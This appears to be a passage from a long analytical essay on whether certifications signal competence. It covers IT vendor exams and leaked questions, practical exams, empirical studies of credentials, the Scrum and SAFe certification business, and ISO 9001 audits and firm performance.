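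To see how much damage leaked questions can do, suppose 100 people take an exam and 30 of them are competent. The exam is reasonably good, so 90% of the competent candidates pass and only 30% of the others do. Certificates then go to 27 competent people and 21 others. An employer who hires one of these 48 holders at random has a 56% chance of getting someone competent, compared with 30% for hiring any candidate at random.

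If leaked questions then raise the incompetent candidates' pass rate to 70%, they receive 49 certificates instead of 21. The competent share of certificate holders falls to 36% (27 of 76), barely above the 30% the employer started with. Each competent person's certificate becomes much weaker evidence of skill, even though they are no worse at the job.

In general, if a share *c* of candidates is competent, and the competent pass at rate *a* and the rest at rate *b*, the share of holders who are competent is

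*ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*).

When *a* and *b* are equal, this is *c*, and the certificate carries no information. The formula also shows two ways a certificate can lose value even if its questions stay secret.

The first is a change in who takes the exam, because a boom attracts beginners. If only 10 of the 100 candidates are competent and the original pass rates still apply, 9 competent people and 27 others pass, so only 25% of holders are competent. An employer who relied on last year's holders will be disappointed by this year's, even though the exam is as good as before.

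Retakes have a similar effect. If everyone who fails tries once more, with the same chance of passing, the pass rates rise to 99% for competent candidates and 51% for the rest. The competent share of those who pass then falls from 56% to about 45%. Real candidates also learn between attempts, so the fall could be smaller if they learn the subject or larger if they only learn how to pass the exam.

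An employer would need to know *a*, *b* and *c* to interpret a certificate, but vendors hardly ever published even the overall pass rate. Of the vendors Adelman examined, only Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system, disclosed its pass rate.

### Practical exams

Red Hat's figure was 60%, for an exam in which candidates did the work instead of answering questions about it. The Red Hat Certified Engineer exam lasted six hours. Candidates spent two and a half hours installing and configuring a system and another two and a half finding and repairing faults in one. Cisco, which makes equipment that directs traffic between networks, went further with its Cisco Certified Internetwork Expert (CCIE) certificate. Candidates took a two-hour written exam, then spent two days in a laboratory, where they had to build a network and restore it after faults.

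Such an exam makes memorised answers less useful. A candidate may know in advance that part of the network will fail, but still has to find the fault and fix it. If 80% of competent candidates and 5% of the others passed, the earlier group of 100 would include 24 competent holders and three or four others, so about 87% of holders would be competent. But six competent people would fail, compared with three under the written exam.

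These certificates were also expensive and rare. A practical exam cost about $1,000, and Cisco had only 4,996 CCIEs in July 2000, when Microsoft had more than 50 times as many MCSEs. An easier certificate better suits a consultancy that needs ten certified people by the end of the year, or a vendor that wants a large workforce for its products. Both companies kept their practical exams, but Cisco has since shortened its laboratory exam to one day.

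In July 2021 Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced practical tests, called "exam labs", in a new version of its mass-market associate-level exam for system administrators (AWS, 2021). It was the first AWS certification exam to include them. Candidates had to build solutions with the tools they would use at work, as well as answer multiple-choice questions. AWS removed the labs on 28 March 2023, calling the removal temporary and saying that it wanted to review them and make them work better for candidates (AWS, 2023).

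That announcement did not specify what needed improving. A live exam can go wrong in more ways than a written one, because each candidate needs a working copy of the system and a technical failure can ruin an honest attempt, but this is only a guess at Amazon's reason. The exam went back to 65 questions, 15 of them unscored, in 130 minutes, according to a notice quoted on AWS re:Post's *SysOps Administrator Associate Exam*. AWS renamed the certificate in September 2025, and an article on DEV Community describes the new version as having only questions.

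Practical testing returned under another name in November 2025, when AWS launched "microcredentials", short assessments in subjects such as responding to security incidents and repairing AI agents. Candidates configure and troubleshoot a live system and answer no multiple-choice questions. The assessments have been free since 2026. AWS says that certifications and microcredentials together validate "both what you know and what you can do". That description is fair, and it should discourage employers from treating the written certificate as proof of practical skill.

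### What certificates do for holders and employers

Certified people may earn more because preparing for the exam taught them something, or because employers trust the certificate. They may also have been more capable, experienced or ambitious before they took the exam, which is a selection effect. These explanations have very different implications for a buyer, and separating them takes a careful study.

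Preparation probably teaches something. People who had recently earned the MCSE told Microsoft they had spent an average of 216 hours preparing, more than five working weeks. Adelman tried practice tests for three certificates after very little study and failed all of them. But hours of study are a poor measure of skill, and a person can spend many of them memorising facts that the next version will make out of date.

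We have learned more from experiments about the value of displaying a credential. In *The Value of Non-Traditional Credentials in the Labor Market*, Athey and Palikot (2024) ran an experiment with Coursera, the online course provider. It covered about 880,000 people who had just completed a course in business or computing and who either came from a developing country or had no degree. Coursera sent a random half of them up to two reminders to put the credential on LinkedIn and let them do so in two clicks. The other half received no reminder and had to copy a link by hand.

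Eight to twelve months later, the researchers examined the LinkedIn profiles of about 40,000 participants. Those who had received the reminders were 2.8 percentage points, or 17%, more likely to display the credential than the control group. About 17% of the control group reported a new job, and the share was about one point higher among those who had received the reminders. Most of the gain seems to have gone to the third of participants with the weakest job prospects, while the results for the other two thirds were too imprecise to show an effect.

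Both groups had completed their courses, so the difference comes from the reminders and, most likely, the credentials they led people to display, rather than from anything the courses taught. Athey and Palikot also estimated that the chance of a new job rose by 24 points for people who displayed a credential because of the reminder. For jobs in technology or management alone, the estimate was 36 points.

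These last figures are hard to take at face value because they are very imprecise, and the estimate for some jobs is higher than the estimate for all jobs. They are also valid only if the reminders worked solely by putting credentials on profiles. The first reminder opened with a question about whether people wanted to boost their career, which may have prompted a few to apply for jobs. The researchers checked whether the reminders had led people to fill in the rest of their profiles and found an average difference of only six characters, but this check would not reveal extra applications. The one-point gain is more reliable, and it is worthwhile because the reminders cost almost nothing.

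An experiment with young, mostly unemployed South Africans also suggests that jobseekers benefit from showing employers their assessment results. In *Job Search and Hiring with Two sided Limited Information About Workseekers Skills* (2021), participants took assessments of skills such as communication and numeracy. Those who received their results in a form they could credibly share with firms did better in the labour market. The finding is encouraging for people whom employers would otherwise overlook, though the assessments covered general skills rather than a new technology.

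Computing tests on a freelance platform are closer to the vendors' exams. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2022), in *Do Microcredentials Help New Workers Enter the Market?*, followed 46,791 freelancers over nine years on a large website where employers post short projects. Freelancers could take any of more than 300 multiple-choice tests, in subjects from programming languages to office software. Their profiles showed only the tests they passed, with the scores, and anyone who failed could retake the test after one to six months.

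The study compared each freelancer's earnings in the two weeks before and after passing a test. Earnings rose by 8.9% on average. Nearly all of the increase came from better-paid projects, worth about $30 more each, rather than additional ones. A freelancer would have to pass about 63 tests to win one extra project. The increase in project value was up to one and a half times as large for freelancers with no history on the site, which fits the idea that a certificate partly substitutes for references.

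Kässi and Lehdonvirta attribute the gain to employers' greater confidence, because two weeks is too short for a freelancer to become much more productive. A second comparison, with similar freelancers who had not taken a test, gave almost the same result, which suggests that the gain did not come from freelancers taking tests just before a period of harder work. Employers also seem to have considered scores as well as passes, since higher scores went with larger gains in earnings in the study's final results (2024).

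None of this shows whether certified people do better work. The most useful evidence on that comes from *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, a study by Paulo Goes of Tulane University and three colleagues. It examines another case, in which a large freelance platform unexpectedly stopped charging for its certification tests. The researchers could then compare the performance of certified workers before and after the change, measured by the rating an employer gave at the end of a job and whether the employer hired the same person again.

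When the tests still cost money, employers gave certified workers somewhat higher ratings and rehired them more often, even after the researchers allowed for experience and earlier ratings. The raw difference in ratings was small, 6.09 against 5.77 out of 10. Individual ratings varied so much that an employer could have learned only a little about any one person from a certificate.

Once the tests became free, many more people attempted them and the pass rate fell sharply. Certified workers' share of hires rose from about 4% in the six months before the change to about 24% in the six months after it. Those who earned their certificates through free tests did no better than uncertified workers on either measure, according to the study's online appendices. Employers noticed this, became less likely to favour certified applicants and paid them a smaller premium. Inexperienced workers, who had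 no ratings to show instead, lost the most.

In the researchers' model, an exam fee deters weaker candidates even though everyone pays the same amount. Preparing is harder for weaker candidates, so the weakest of those who would take a free exam are only just willing to take it. A fee is enough to put them off, and they take the exam once it is removed.

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, with good workers rarer than bad ones, as in the model. If everyone above 0.5 takes the test, certified workers have an average quality of 0.67 and uncertified workers 0.22. If the cut-off falls to 0.2, the averages become 0.47 and 0.10. Both averages fall although nobody's ability changes, and the gap between them narrows from 0.44 to 0.37.

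A fee also keeps out good workers who cannot afford it. Under the same model, a better remedy would be a test that is cheap to enter but much harder for weak candidates to pass than for strong ones. Amazon's free practical assessments could work this way if candidates cannot get someone else to do them.

These studies cover short online courses and quick tests, and a vendor certificate that takes 216 hours of preparation may be more informative. An employer who pays extra for a certified worker may also expect more and give lower ratings for the same work. But I know of no reason to assume that a written exam predicts performance well just because it is longer.

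### Why salary surveys cannot answer the question

Sellers of certificates usually offer simpler evidence, the salaries of certified people, and journalists have repeated it. PBS's *High Tech Universities* gave the starting salary of an MCSE as $60,000, even after what it called a recent economic slump. Such figures don't show what the same people would have earned without the certificate.

Suppose experienced engineers earn $60,000 and beginners earn $40,000, with or without a certificate. If 80% of certificate holders are experienced but only 20% of other engineers are, holders will earn $56,000 on average and the others $44,000. A survey would show certified engineers earning $12,000 more, but the entire difference would be a selection effect.

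Employers are also likely to sponsor people they already value and intend to promote, so a rise in pay after the exam may have been coming anyway. Partner programmes can raise holders' pay too, because a consultancy will pay extra to keep its tier. That premium has little to do with how well the engineer works.

Selection can also hide a gain. Kässi and Lehdonvirta found that each certificate was associated with projects worth 9.7% more when they compared the same freelancers before and after a test, but about 1% less when they compared different freelancers with one another, even after allowing for ratings and experience. Their earlier paper, *Do Digital Skill Certificates Help New Workers Enter the Market?* (2019), describes this as negative selection, meaning that the freelancers who collected the most certificates tended to have weaker prospects for other reasons. A salary survey on that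 platform would have suggested that the tests did not help the people who took them.

Asking employers avoids some of these difficulties but introduces others. The Alexis de Tocqueville Institution's *Familiarity Breeds Respect*, a think tank's study of the MCSE, found that recruiters who worked with MCSE holders rated their ability highly and hired them at least as often as people with four-year degrees. This is good evidence that the certificate helped people get hired, but weaker evidence of skill, because recruiters disappointed by MCSE holders may have stopped working with them, and recruiters rarely see how a network runs a year later.

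### Written exams when AI can answer the questions

AI models can now pass written exams of this kind. If candidates can consult one during the test, competent and incompetent people will pass at nearly the same rate. In the earlier example, if 95% of both groups pass, 30% of certificate holders are competent, the same share as among all candidates, so the certificate is no evidence of competence. Unsupervised tests, such as Microsoft's online renewals, are the most exposed to this problem.

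A supervised exam without AI still measures what a person can remember and work out alone. That knowledge has some value at work, because an engineer who understands how a network assigns permissions can notice when a model proposes a setting that would expose patients' records. Chris Rudge similarly noticed Deloitte's false references because he knew the law. But recalling the right command used to be a larger part of the job, and an employer can now get that command from a model for very little money.

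Practical exams have the same problem, because AI agents can configure systems and repair faults and not only answer questions, so they need a supervisor as much as written exams do. Alternatively, the examiner could allow AI and make the task harder, for instance by giving candidates a system in which the obvious repair causes a second fault. Passing would then depend on whether the candidate checks the model's work before accepting it, which is closer to what an employer now needs to know.

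## How did agile methods become a certification business, and what did buyers get?

Agile development is less clearly defined than the products that software vendors' exams cover. It is a way of working in which a team builds software in short cycles, shows each working piece to the people who will use it, and changes its plans in response. Trainers have sold courses and certificates in it to millions of people. Companies that adopted agile methods probably got somewhat better projects, but there is hardly any evidence that the certificates identified the people who could deliver them.

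Ken Schwaber and Jeff Sutherland developed Scrum, the most common agile method, in the early 1990s. A Scrum team works in "sprints" of four weeks or less, each of which should end with usable software. The team meets for about 15 minutes a day to coordinate. A Product Owner decides what the team should build next, and a Scrum Master helps everyone follow the method and removes obstacles. A Scrum Master doesn't have to write code, so people who had never been programmers could train for the role.

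### From a manifesto to a two-day course

In February 2001 seventeen software specialists met at a ski resort in Utah and wrote the Manifesto for Agile Software Development. They were reacting against what critics call the "waterfall" method, in which managers fix the requirements at the start and programmers finish each stage before beginning the next. The manifesto puts "working software over comprehensive documentation" and responding to change over following a plan, as Posner recounts in *Agile and the Long Crisis of Software* (2022). Its four values take up 68 words. A book on a single branded method, by contrast, would often run to several hundred pages, according to Dalcher (2022), in *Is it time to rethink agile?*

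The manifesto was too short to contain procedures, so a company that wanted to become agile needed somebody to explain how. Schwaber, who had signed it, founded two organisations that could help, according to Scrum.org's profile, *Ken Schwaber*. The Agile Alliance was a membership body, and the Scrum Alliance sold certificates. The most popular certificate was the Certified ScrumMaster (CSM).

At first, people became Certified ScrumMasters by attending a two-day course. The Scrum Alliance scheduled an online test for October 2009, weeks after saying it would postpone it. By summer 2010, more than 70,000 people held the certificate, according to InfoQ's *Interview with Ken Schwaber, Part1* (2010), and many of them had probably never taken a test.

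Schwaber left the Scrum Alliance at about the same time and founded a rival, Scrum.org. He told InfoQ that he wanted to improve the skills of developers on Scrum teams and to base certification on assessment, "so we really knew who knew Scrum and who didn't". He said both aims were outside the Scrum Alliance's interests.

Scrum.org's entry-level exam, Professional Scrum Master I, has about 80 questions, lasts an hour and requires a score of 85%. The exam is demanding, but it mostly tests knowledge of the *Scrum Guide*, the official description of the method. *Prompting GPT-5 on Scrum Certification Questions* (Perkusich, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI model GPT-5 on 993 practice questions. It scored 88% to 89%, depending on the wording of the prompt, and did best on matters the guide defines exactly. A Scrum Master who knew the guide just as well might still be unable to settle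 an argument between a programmer and a customer.

Scrum offers little guidance on coordinating dozens of teams, which was a further problem for large companies. The software methodologist Dean Leffingwell created the Scaled Agile Framework (SAFe), which adds roles and planning meetings above the individual team. His company, Scaled Agile, taught its first SAFe course to 34 students in 2012 and had trained 200,000 people by January 2018, according to Scaled Agile (2018). The company now says it has trained more than 2 million.

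SAFe has its own certificates for executives, Scrum Masters, advanced Scrum Masters, consultants and others. Holders of the SAFe Agilist certificate, which follows the introductory course, must renew their badge every year, according to Scaled Agile's *The Professional Development Value of SAFe® Agilist Certification* (2025). Viget's *Pursuing A Professional Certification In Scrum* notes that Scrum.org's certificates last for life. Annual renewal gives a scheme owner a reason to keep its syllabus current, as well as continuing income from people it has already taught.

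### Where the money went

The scheme owners license trainers, who sell the courses to learners or their employers. In February 2026, the training company Spoclearn offered Danish customers the two-day introductory SAFe course online for 3,924 kroner (roughly €525), including the exam.

Agile certification businesses also sold classes to trainers. Dan North, a software developer who had worked on early agile projects, complained in 2016 that to call yourself a Scrum Master you needed an expensive two-day class from someone who had taken an "eye-wateringly expensive" class for trainers. SAFe's class for trainers lasted four days, according to a course description from CGI, a technology consultancy. The first two days were the introductory course, which was meant to give participants the basis for teaching SAFe. An exam followed. Scaled Agile could expand very quickly because every class of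 consultants could include people who would go on to teach their own classes.

Ron Jeffries, who co-wrote the Agile Manifesto and was for some years a Certified Scrum Trainer, says the organisations at the top take a fixed fee for each certificate. He says the price of training has fallen as more trainers have entered the market and courses have moved online, but he expects this to do the top organisations little harm.

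Suppose a trainer teaches 20 people at €525 each and owes the scheme owner €50 per certificate, a fee invented for this example. The class brings in €10,500, of which the trainer keeps €9,500 before other costs. If competition halves the price, the trainer keeps €4,250, while the scheme owner still receives €1,000. The scheme owner's income therefore depends on how many people take the course, and hardly at all on what the course is worth to them.

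Judging by the number of certificate holders, the CSM course seems to have been the easiest to sell. When Jeffries counted, nearly half a million people were CSMs and about 100,000 were certified Product Owners, but fewer than 6,000 were Certified Scrum Professionals, a more advanced grade, and fewer than 5,000 were Certified Scrum Developers. He concluded that a given CSM had less than a one in a hundred chance of having even one certified developer on the team. Developers can be skilled without a certificate, so the figures don't show that teams lacked skill, but they do show that better training for developers, Schwaber's first aim, had attracted few buyers.

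Employers often didn't know what a Scrum certificate required. AmbySoft's *Scrum Certification* (2010) surveyed 325 people in the field. Among those who were not certified trainers, 41% said hiring managers in their organisation understood what it took to become a Certified ScrumMaster (CSM). Among the trainers, who sell the certificate, 75% believed that managers understood. The respondents had volunteered through social media and a mailing list, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between the two groups is large.

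Other sellers tried to exploit the CSM's reputation for being easy. The Project Management Institute (PMI), an American professional body, launched its own agile certificate and called it "more credible than existing entry-level, training or exam-only based offerings", according to *PMI Launches Agile Certification* on Rebel's Guide to PM.

Mountain Goat Software, the training company of the Scrum Alliance co-founder Mike Cohn, is unusually open about what a certificate adds. Its *Certified ScrumMaster* recommends the CSM course to clients that need the credential. Where "stronger on-the-job capability matters most", it recommends a course without a certificate, which trainers can adapt to the client's own difficulties. The company sells both courses, so its advice is not disinterested. But a fixed syllabus does leave less time for a client's particular problems, a drawback of certification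 that buyers can easily overlook.

### The founders' complaints and the replies

Jeffries thinks the business did harm. He calls it "Dark Scrum" when a company sends its managers on a Scrum course but doesn't teach its programmers the skills that the method depends on. The team can't produce reliable software every two weeks. Managers, who expected fast progress, conclude that the programmers aren't working hard enough and put more pressure on them. The programmers then make more mistakes, which slows progress further. So he thinks the harm falls on the programmers, who never bought the course. He would teach developers the practices of Extreme Programming, another agile method, alongside Scrum.

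Jeffries also complains that there has "never been any consistent assessment" of whether Scrum training helps companies adopt Scrum successfully, and that the Scrum Alliance did not know what its trainers taught or how their results differed.

North objects to what certificates do to a community. A group can form around shared values, with people nearer to the centre or further from it, or around a boundary, with people either in or out. A certificate is a very effective boundary. Once the group is large, North argues, its members come to value the certificate for its own sake, and the certifier, which profits from each one, is happy to encourage them. Practices that began as good advice, such as a short daily meeting, then become ceremonies whose purpose people have forgotten.

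Martin Fowler, another author of the manifesto, blames the customers as well. He told Thoughtworks that many organisations "don't actually want to learn the hard part of doing it". He calls the result "semantic diffusion", in which a term's original meaning weakens and eventually disappears as more people use it.

Programmers whom Posner interviewed had more everyday complaints. Some found that the daily meeting had become a form of surveillance, in which they had to justify their time. Managers had started using "story points", which teams had invented as a rough private measure of effort, to set deadlines and judge performance. When people objected, others would tell them that they had not experienced real agile. That defence makes the method very hard to criticise. Consultants could always defend re-engineering in the same way, by saying that a client had never really done it.

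These complaints have good replies. Fowler himself calls dilution "the price of success", because nobody bothers to imitate an idea without value. Jeffries reports that people at the Scrum Alliance describe the CSM as a first small step towards learning Scrum. That is a reasonable use of two days, though an employer reading a CV may not know that the certificate only shows that its holder has started learning.

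Software development before agile was often worse. Posner cites an estimate by the industry consultant Peter Varhol that in the early 1990s the average business application took three years to go from idea to finished product. North recalls that 18 months between releases was then considered ambitious, and that a team which promised working software in 12 weeks had to change almost everything about how it worked. Even Jeffries says that half-hearted attempts at agile methods usually bring some improvement, though elsewhere he writes that Scrum almost always harms people. The first claim is probably about the company's output and the second about programmers' working lives, but neither rests on systematic data.

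The comparison with the 1990s supports agile methods more than it supports the certificates. Posner notes that faster internet connections also helped, because companies no longer had to send customers updates on disks. Still, the two-day courses were a cheap way to introduce hundreds of thousands of people to a different way of working, and some employers would not have paid for them without the certificate.

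### Followers of the fashion

*The Evolutionary Trajectory of the Agile Concept* (Madsen, 2020) treats agile as a management fashion, promoted mainly by consulting firms, authors, conference organisers, trainers and coaches. Business schools were fairly passive, especially at first. The name helped agile spread because few managers want to be the opposite of agile. The concept was also vague enough to be applied beyond software, to marketing, human resources and government.

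According to Madsen, certificates also help a fashion last. A person who has paid for one has a stake in the method's survival, because the certificate loses much of its value if the method goes out of fashion. The half a million CSMs therefore have some reason to recommend Scrum to their next employer. Quality circles had no comparable body of certificate holders, which may be one reason companies dropped them so much sooner, though the two fashions differed in many other ways.

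Madsen relied on published articles, surveys and search data, but it is hard to tell from the surveys how far agile had spread. In one survey, 97% of respondents in 2018 said their organisation used some agile practices. When the consulting firm Bain surveyed managers in general about management tools, 24% said they used agile management. The first survey was about agile itself, so it presumably attracted people interested in it. Both figures also depend on what respondents counted as agile.

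Companies that adopted agile development did very different things under that name. Cram and Newell (2016), in *Mindful revolution or mindless trend?*, studied five such organisations and sorted them into three kinds. "Crusaders" used only agile methods, in a pure form. "Tailors" combined them with traditional methods to suit their circumstances. "Dabblers" kept their traditional approach and added a few agile ceremonies. Agile was a passing trend in some of the organisations but had become part of the processes and culture of others.

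Five cases can't show how common each kind is, but they help explain how a company could pay for Scrum courses and see little change. A dabbler might send its project managers on the CSM course, rename them Scrum Masters and introduce a daily meeting, while still fixing every requirement a year in advance. Its staff would hold the same certificates as a crusader's or a tailor's, so a client choosing between these companies would have to ask when each last changed a plan because of something a user said.

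### Did projects go better?

Agile projects generally do better than others in surveys of people who worked on them. *Does agile work?*, a summary by the British Association for Project Management, describes a quantitative analysis that found a positive effect on project success. These findings do not show that agile fulfils Jeff Sutherland's promise of twice the work in half the time.

Jørgensen (2018), in *Do Agile Methods Work for Large Software Projects?*, asked participants at a seminar in Oslo about their most recent project and got 101 usable answers. A project counted as acceptable if it was at least acceptable on client benefits, cost control and time control. Among projects with budgets below €1 million, 72% of the agile ones and 60% of the non-agile ones met this standard. Among those above €10 million, 67% of the agile projects and none of the non-agile ones met it.

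The dramatic difference in the second comparison rests on only three large non-agile projects, though another six of medium size also failed to meet the standard. Jørgensen warns of a possible selection effect, because more competent clients and suppliers may have been more likely to choose agile methods. Respondents also rated how agile a project had been after they knew its outcome, and those who believed in agile may have decided that a failed project was never properly agile. The survey is still evidence against the once common view that agile methods suit only small projects.

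Once a company adopts agile methods, the choice of brand seems to make little difference. In *Do Agile Scaling Approaches Make A Difference?*, Verwijs and Russo (2023) surveyed 15,078 members of 4,013 agile teams, and 1,841 clients, users and other stakeholders of 529 of those teams. They compared teams using SAFe with teams using two simpler frameworks, methods their companies had devised, or no such framework. Effectiveness and stakeholders' satisfaction differed too little between these groups to matter in practice, and a team's experience with agile methods mattered more than the framework it used.

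Teams volunteered for this survey, and companies did not choose their frameworks at random, so SAFe might have helped some that would otherwise have struggled. But the result gives a company little reason to pay more for SAFe than for a simpler framework. Verwijs and Russo also describe an earlier review of six academic studies of SAFe and 47 case studies supplied by SAFe's developers. Specific business benefits, such as better quality and faster delivery, appeared only in the developers' case studies.

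A more recent survey is less encouraging about agile methods themselves. Hanslo and Tanner (2026), in *Predicting Agile Success*, asked 208 practitioners, more than half of them from organisations in Africa, to rate a recent agile project. They found no statistically significant relationship between how fully a project followed agile principles and its cost, schedule or stakeholder satisfaction. Good project management, project governance and team effectiveness each had a significant relationship with at least one of these outcomes.

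This doesn't refute the earlier findings, because every project in the survey was agile to some degree. Some of the survey's results may also be due to chance. Hanslo and Tanner tested 54 relationships and found five that were significant at the 5% level, when two or three would be likely to appear even if no factor had any effect. The link between project management and stakeholders' satisfaction is strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the links with cost and schedule may not be. If the main result is right, a company gains more from having a well-run team than from following Scrum more strictly.

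There is less evidence on Scrum Masters. Their job often differs from the one in the syllabus. *A Study of the Scrum Master's Role* (2017) identified ten activities that Scrum Masters perform, only three of which are conventionally theirs. Many also served as project managers, which created a conflict of interest because they had to protect the team from pressure while answering to management for its progress. In one company's records, teams with a Scrum Master delivered more features, but having one was not strongly linked to how predictable a team's work was or how many defects reached users.

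Even if Scrum Masters reliably helped projects, that would not show that certified ones were better. Researchers seem never to have properly compared the certified with the uncertified. *A Framework of Critical Success Factors for Agile Software Development* (2026) drew 21 factors from 53 papers, including training but not certification. Certification is probably missing because few researchers have studied it, not because they found it useless. A convincing study would compare projects under certified and uncertified Scrum Masters with similar experience or, better, randomly choose which applicants could take the certification course.

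O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in an American database of occupations, nevertheless states that a CSM makes a project more likely to succeed and has knowledge beyond that of a typical project manager. The second claim is hard to believe, given that the course lasts two days.

Sellers promote these certificates mostly by citing pay, as they did with vendors' exams. Scaled Agile advertises salaries $5,000 to $36,000 higher for people with "SAFe experience or certification", but doesn't separate the two. It also says that 83% of open SAFe-related jobs list at least one certificate, which is better evidence that a jobseeker may need one. *A Scrum Certification* (2022), an article on Scrum.org's website, says that recruiters search LinkedIn for the abbreviations of the best-known certificates. Its author had worked in the industry for nine years before earning a first certificate, and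 did not think one was necessary to become good at the job.

### The jobs shrink

Certificates tied to a job title lose value when employers abolish the title. In January 2023 the American bank Capital One announced that it would eliminate its "Agile" job family and move the work into its existing engineering and product management roles. The cuts affected 1,100 positions, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *Capital One scraps 1,100 tech positions* (2023). The bank invited those employees to apply for its other jobs.

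Capital One had been a showcase for certification. Scaled Agile's *Capital One*, a customer success story, reported that everyone on the teams involved had taken a basic agile course before the first round of joint planning. A quarter of the 50 people in Scrum Master roles had the SAFe Scrum Master certificate, and the bank had set a target for certifying more of them.

Capital One may have cut the jobs because it decided that its Scrum Masters added too little, or because its engineers had learned enough from them to carry on alone. Reuters linked the cuts to the maturing of the bank's digital transformation, which supports the second explanation, though a company cutting jobs has good reason to present it that way. *The Future of Agile Roles != The Future of Agility* (2023), published by a trainer on Scrum.org that month, argued that managers and experienced team members should take on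 the Scrum Master's responsibilities anyway. If they do, teams can keep using the method without a dedicated Scrum Master, but that does little to help people who trained for the job and cannot write code.

It is hard to tell how far other employers followed. In *Just been laid off*, a post on Scrum.org's forum, an employee of a large British bank wrote that it was cutting about 1,000 Scrum Master and agile coach jobs and that job boards had only a handful of vacancies left. The writer, also a software engineer with more than ten years' experience, planned to return to programming. This is a single anonymous account that doesn't name the bank.

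The movement's institutions have changed too. On 31 December 2024 the Agile Alliance signed an agreement to join the Project Management Institute, and it now operates as PMI Agile Alliance (PMI, 2025). A developer quoted by Posner recalls that in the early days Schwaber openly wanted to get rid of all project managers. PMI's *Built for Change*, a recent study of agility across whole companies, drew on interviews with more than 30 senior executives and a survey of more than 70 practitioners, whereas the people who wrote the manifesto had mostly consulted one another.

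Certificate sales in 2025 and 2026 are harder to track than the layoffs, because the sellers tend to publish running totals, which cannot fall. Scaled Agile's June 2025 brochure gave a total of 1.4 million people trained, while its 2026 announcements give more than 2 million. The brochure was probably out of date, since otherwise the company would have trained some 600,000 people in about a year, three times as many as in its first five or six years. Neither total shows how many people still pay to renew a certificate each year.

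Both big sellers now offer more than agile certificates. Scrum Alliance's *Annual Report 2025* describes new courses with Northwestern University and the online provider Coursera, and more than four times as many member benefits, including discounts. Scaled Agile has arranged for American federal employees to earn its certificates at no cost to themselves. It has also created "AI-Native", which it describes as a system to help organisations move AI from early trials to company-wide use.

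## Do organisations certified to process standards perform better?

An auditor has to inspect a company's work before it can get a certificate for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, whereas a person can earn a Scrum certificate in two days and take it to the next employer. Companies with ISO 9001 certificates tend to be more profitable, grow faster and survive longer than similar companies without them. Part of that advantage existed before certification. The rest seems to depend on whether a company actually changed how it works, which a buyer can't tell from the certificate.

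### How a company earns the certificate

ISO 9001 lets a company design most of its own procedures. A supplier of X-ray software, for example, has to decide which of its activities its quality management system covers, set quality objectives, assign responsibilities and keep records. If it promises to investigate every complaint from a hospital within five days, it needs a procedure for this and a record of each complaint. It must also audit itself, and its senior managers must review the results.

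An outside certifier then audits the company in two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the documents and checks that the company is ready for the second. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether staff follow the procedures. The auditor might pick eight complaints and trace each one from the hospital's first call to the corrected software. To get the certificate, the company must correct any serious failings and have an acceptable plan for correcting minor ones.

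The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a shorter "surveillance" audit, which covers part of the system, and does a fuller audit before renewal. Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard to which KPMG's Canadian firm is certified, follow the same cycle.

These audits have limits even when the certifier is honest about the client that pays it. The company usually knows when the auditor is coming and can tidy its records. The certificate may cover only one of its sites. The auditor also compares the company's work largely with the company's own procedures, so a company that allows itself thirty days to investigate a complaint can pass as easily as one that allows five.

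Preparing for a first certificate typically takes 6 to 18 months, according to *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005). (ISO 9000 is the family of standards that includes ISO 9001.) Besides paying auditors and consultants, the company uses a good deal of its employees' time.

### More than a million certificates

ISO introduced its 9000 series of standards in the late 1980s, and by the end of 2001 more than 560,000 sites in 159 countries had adopted them. Customers' demands drove much of this growth. Earlier research cited by Corbett and colleagues found that American firms that exported more to Europe were more likely to seek certification. In *ISO 9000*, Boiral (2003) observed that managers often had to adopt the system without really knowing what it required.

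Such managers were natural clients for consultants, who could write the procedures, train the staff and rehearse them for the auditor's questions. An accredited certifier is not allowed to sell this help to a company it certifies, so preparing firms for audit became a separate trade. Its quality could range from teaching a factory to control its stock and trace its defects, as Accenture did near Mumbai, to selling it a standard manual with the factory's name filled in.

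The number of certificates has both fallen and risen since then. Woods's *The value of ISO certification* reports 1.06 million valid ISO 9001 certificates in 2017, 4% fewer than a year earlier. ISO counted 916,842 in 2020 and 1,265,216 in a later survey. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* gives the latest figures, 1,474,118 certificates covering about 2.3 million sites. These counts include only certificates from accredited certifiers (ISO, 2017).

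GlobalSTD also presents the 2024 total as a 76% rise on 2023, which is misleading because China did not report its certificates for 2023, as Kline points out in *ISO 9001 Certification Number*. In 2024 China had 651,851 certificates, 44% of the world's total. Without China, the 2024 count is about 822,000, slightly below the 837,978 recorded for 2023. The United States had only 28,783 certificates in 2024, compared with more than 38,000 certified sites in 2001. One certificate can now cover several sites, so the real fall may be smaller, but American companies have clearly not rushed to get certified recently.

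### Profits before and after

Corbett and colleagues carried out one of the most careful studies of whether certification pays. They spent more than two years matching a register of American certificates to the accounts of 7,238 publicly traded manufacturers for 1987 to 1997. Of these manufacturers, 1,103 had received at least one certificate. The researchers then removed firms with missing accounts, extreme results or no suitable comparison, which left 554 certified firms.

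The certified firms were already more profitable than others before they applied, so a simple comparison would have included a selection effect. Corbett and colleagues therefore paired each firm with an uncertified one from the same industry. Two years before the certificate, the partner's return on assets (operating income divided by assets) had to be within 10% of the certified firm's, and its assets had to be between half and double. If *P* is the certified firm's return and *C* its partner's, the gain from certification is

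(*P* after − *P* before) − (*C* after − *C* before).

Certified firms began with an average return of 15.7%. By three years after certification, they had gained 3.9 percentage points on their partners, about a quarter of their starting return. Their production costs as a share of sales had also fallen by 3.3 points more than their partners'. But many certified firms were earning little more than before, while their partners' returns had dropped. For example, a certified firm whose return rose from 15.7% to 16.0% while its partner's fell from 15.7% to 12.1% would count as gaining 3.9 points.

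One possible explanation is that the partners were having an unusually good year when the researchers chose them. If so, their returns should have jumped just before the match. The researchers found some sign of this when they matched firms on profitability alone, but not when they also matched on size.

Another possibility is that the certified firms were already improving. In the main comparison, they had gained about 0.7 points on their partners in the year before the match. At that rate they would have gained 3.5 points over five years, which is nearly the whole effect. But when Corbett and colleagues compared each certified firm with the average of all its close matches instead of the closest one, the earlier improvement disappeared and the later gain was still 4.1 points.

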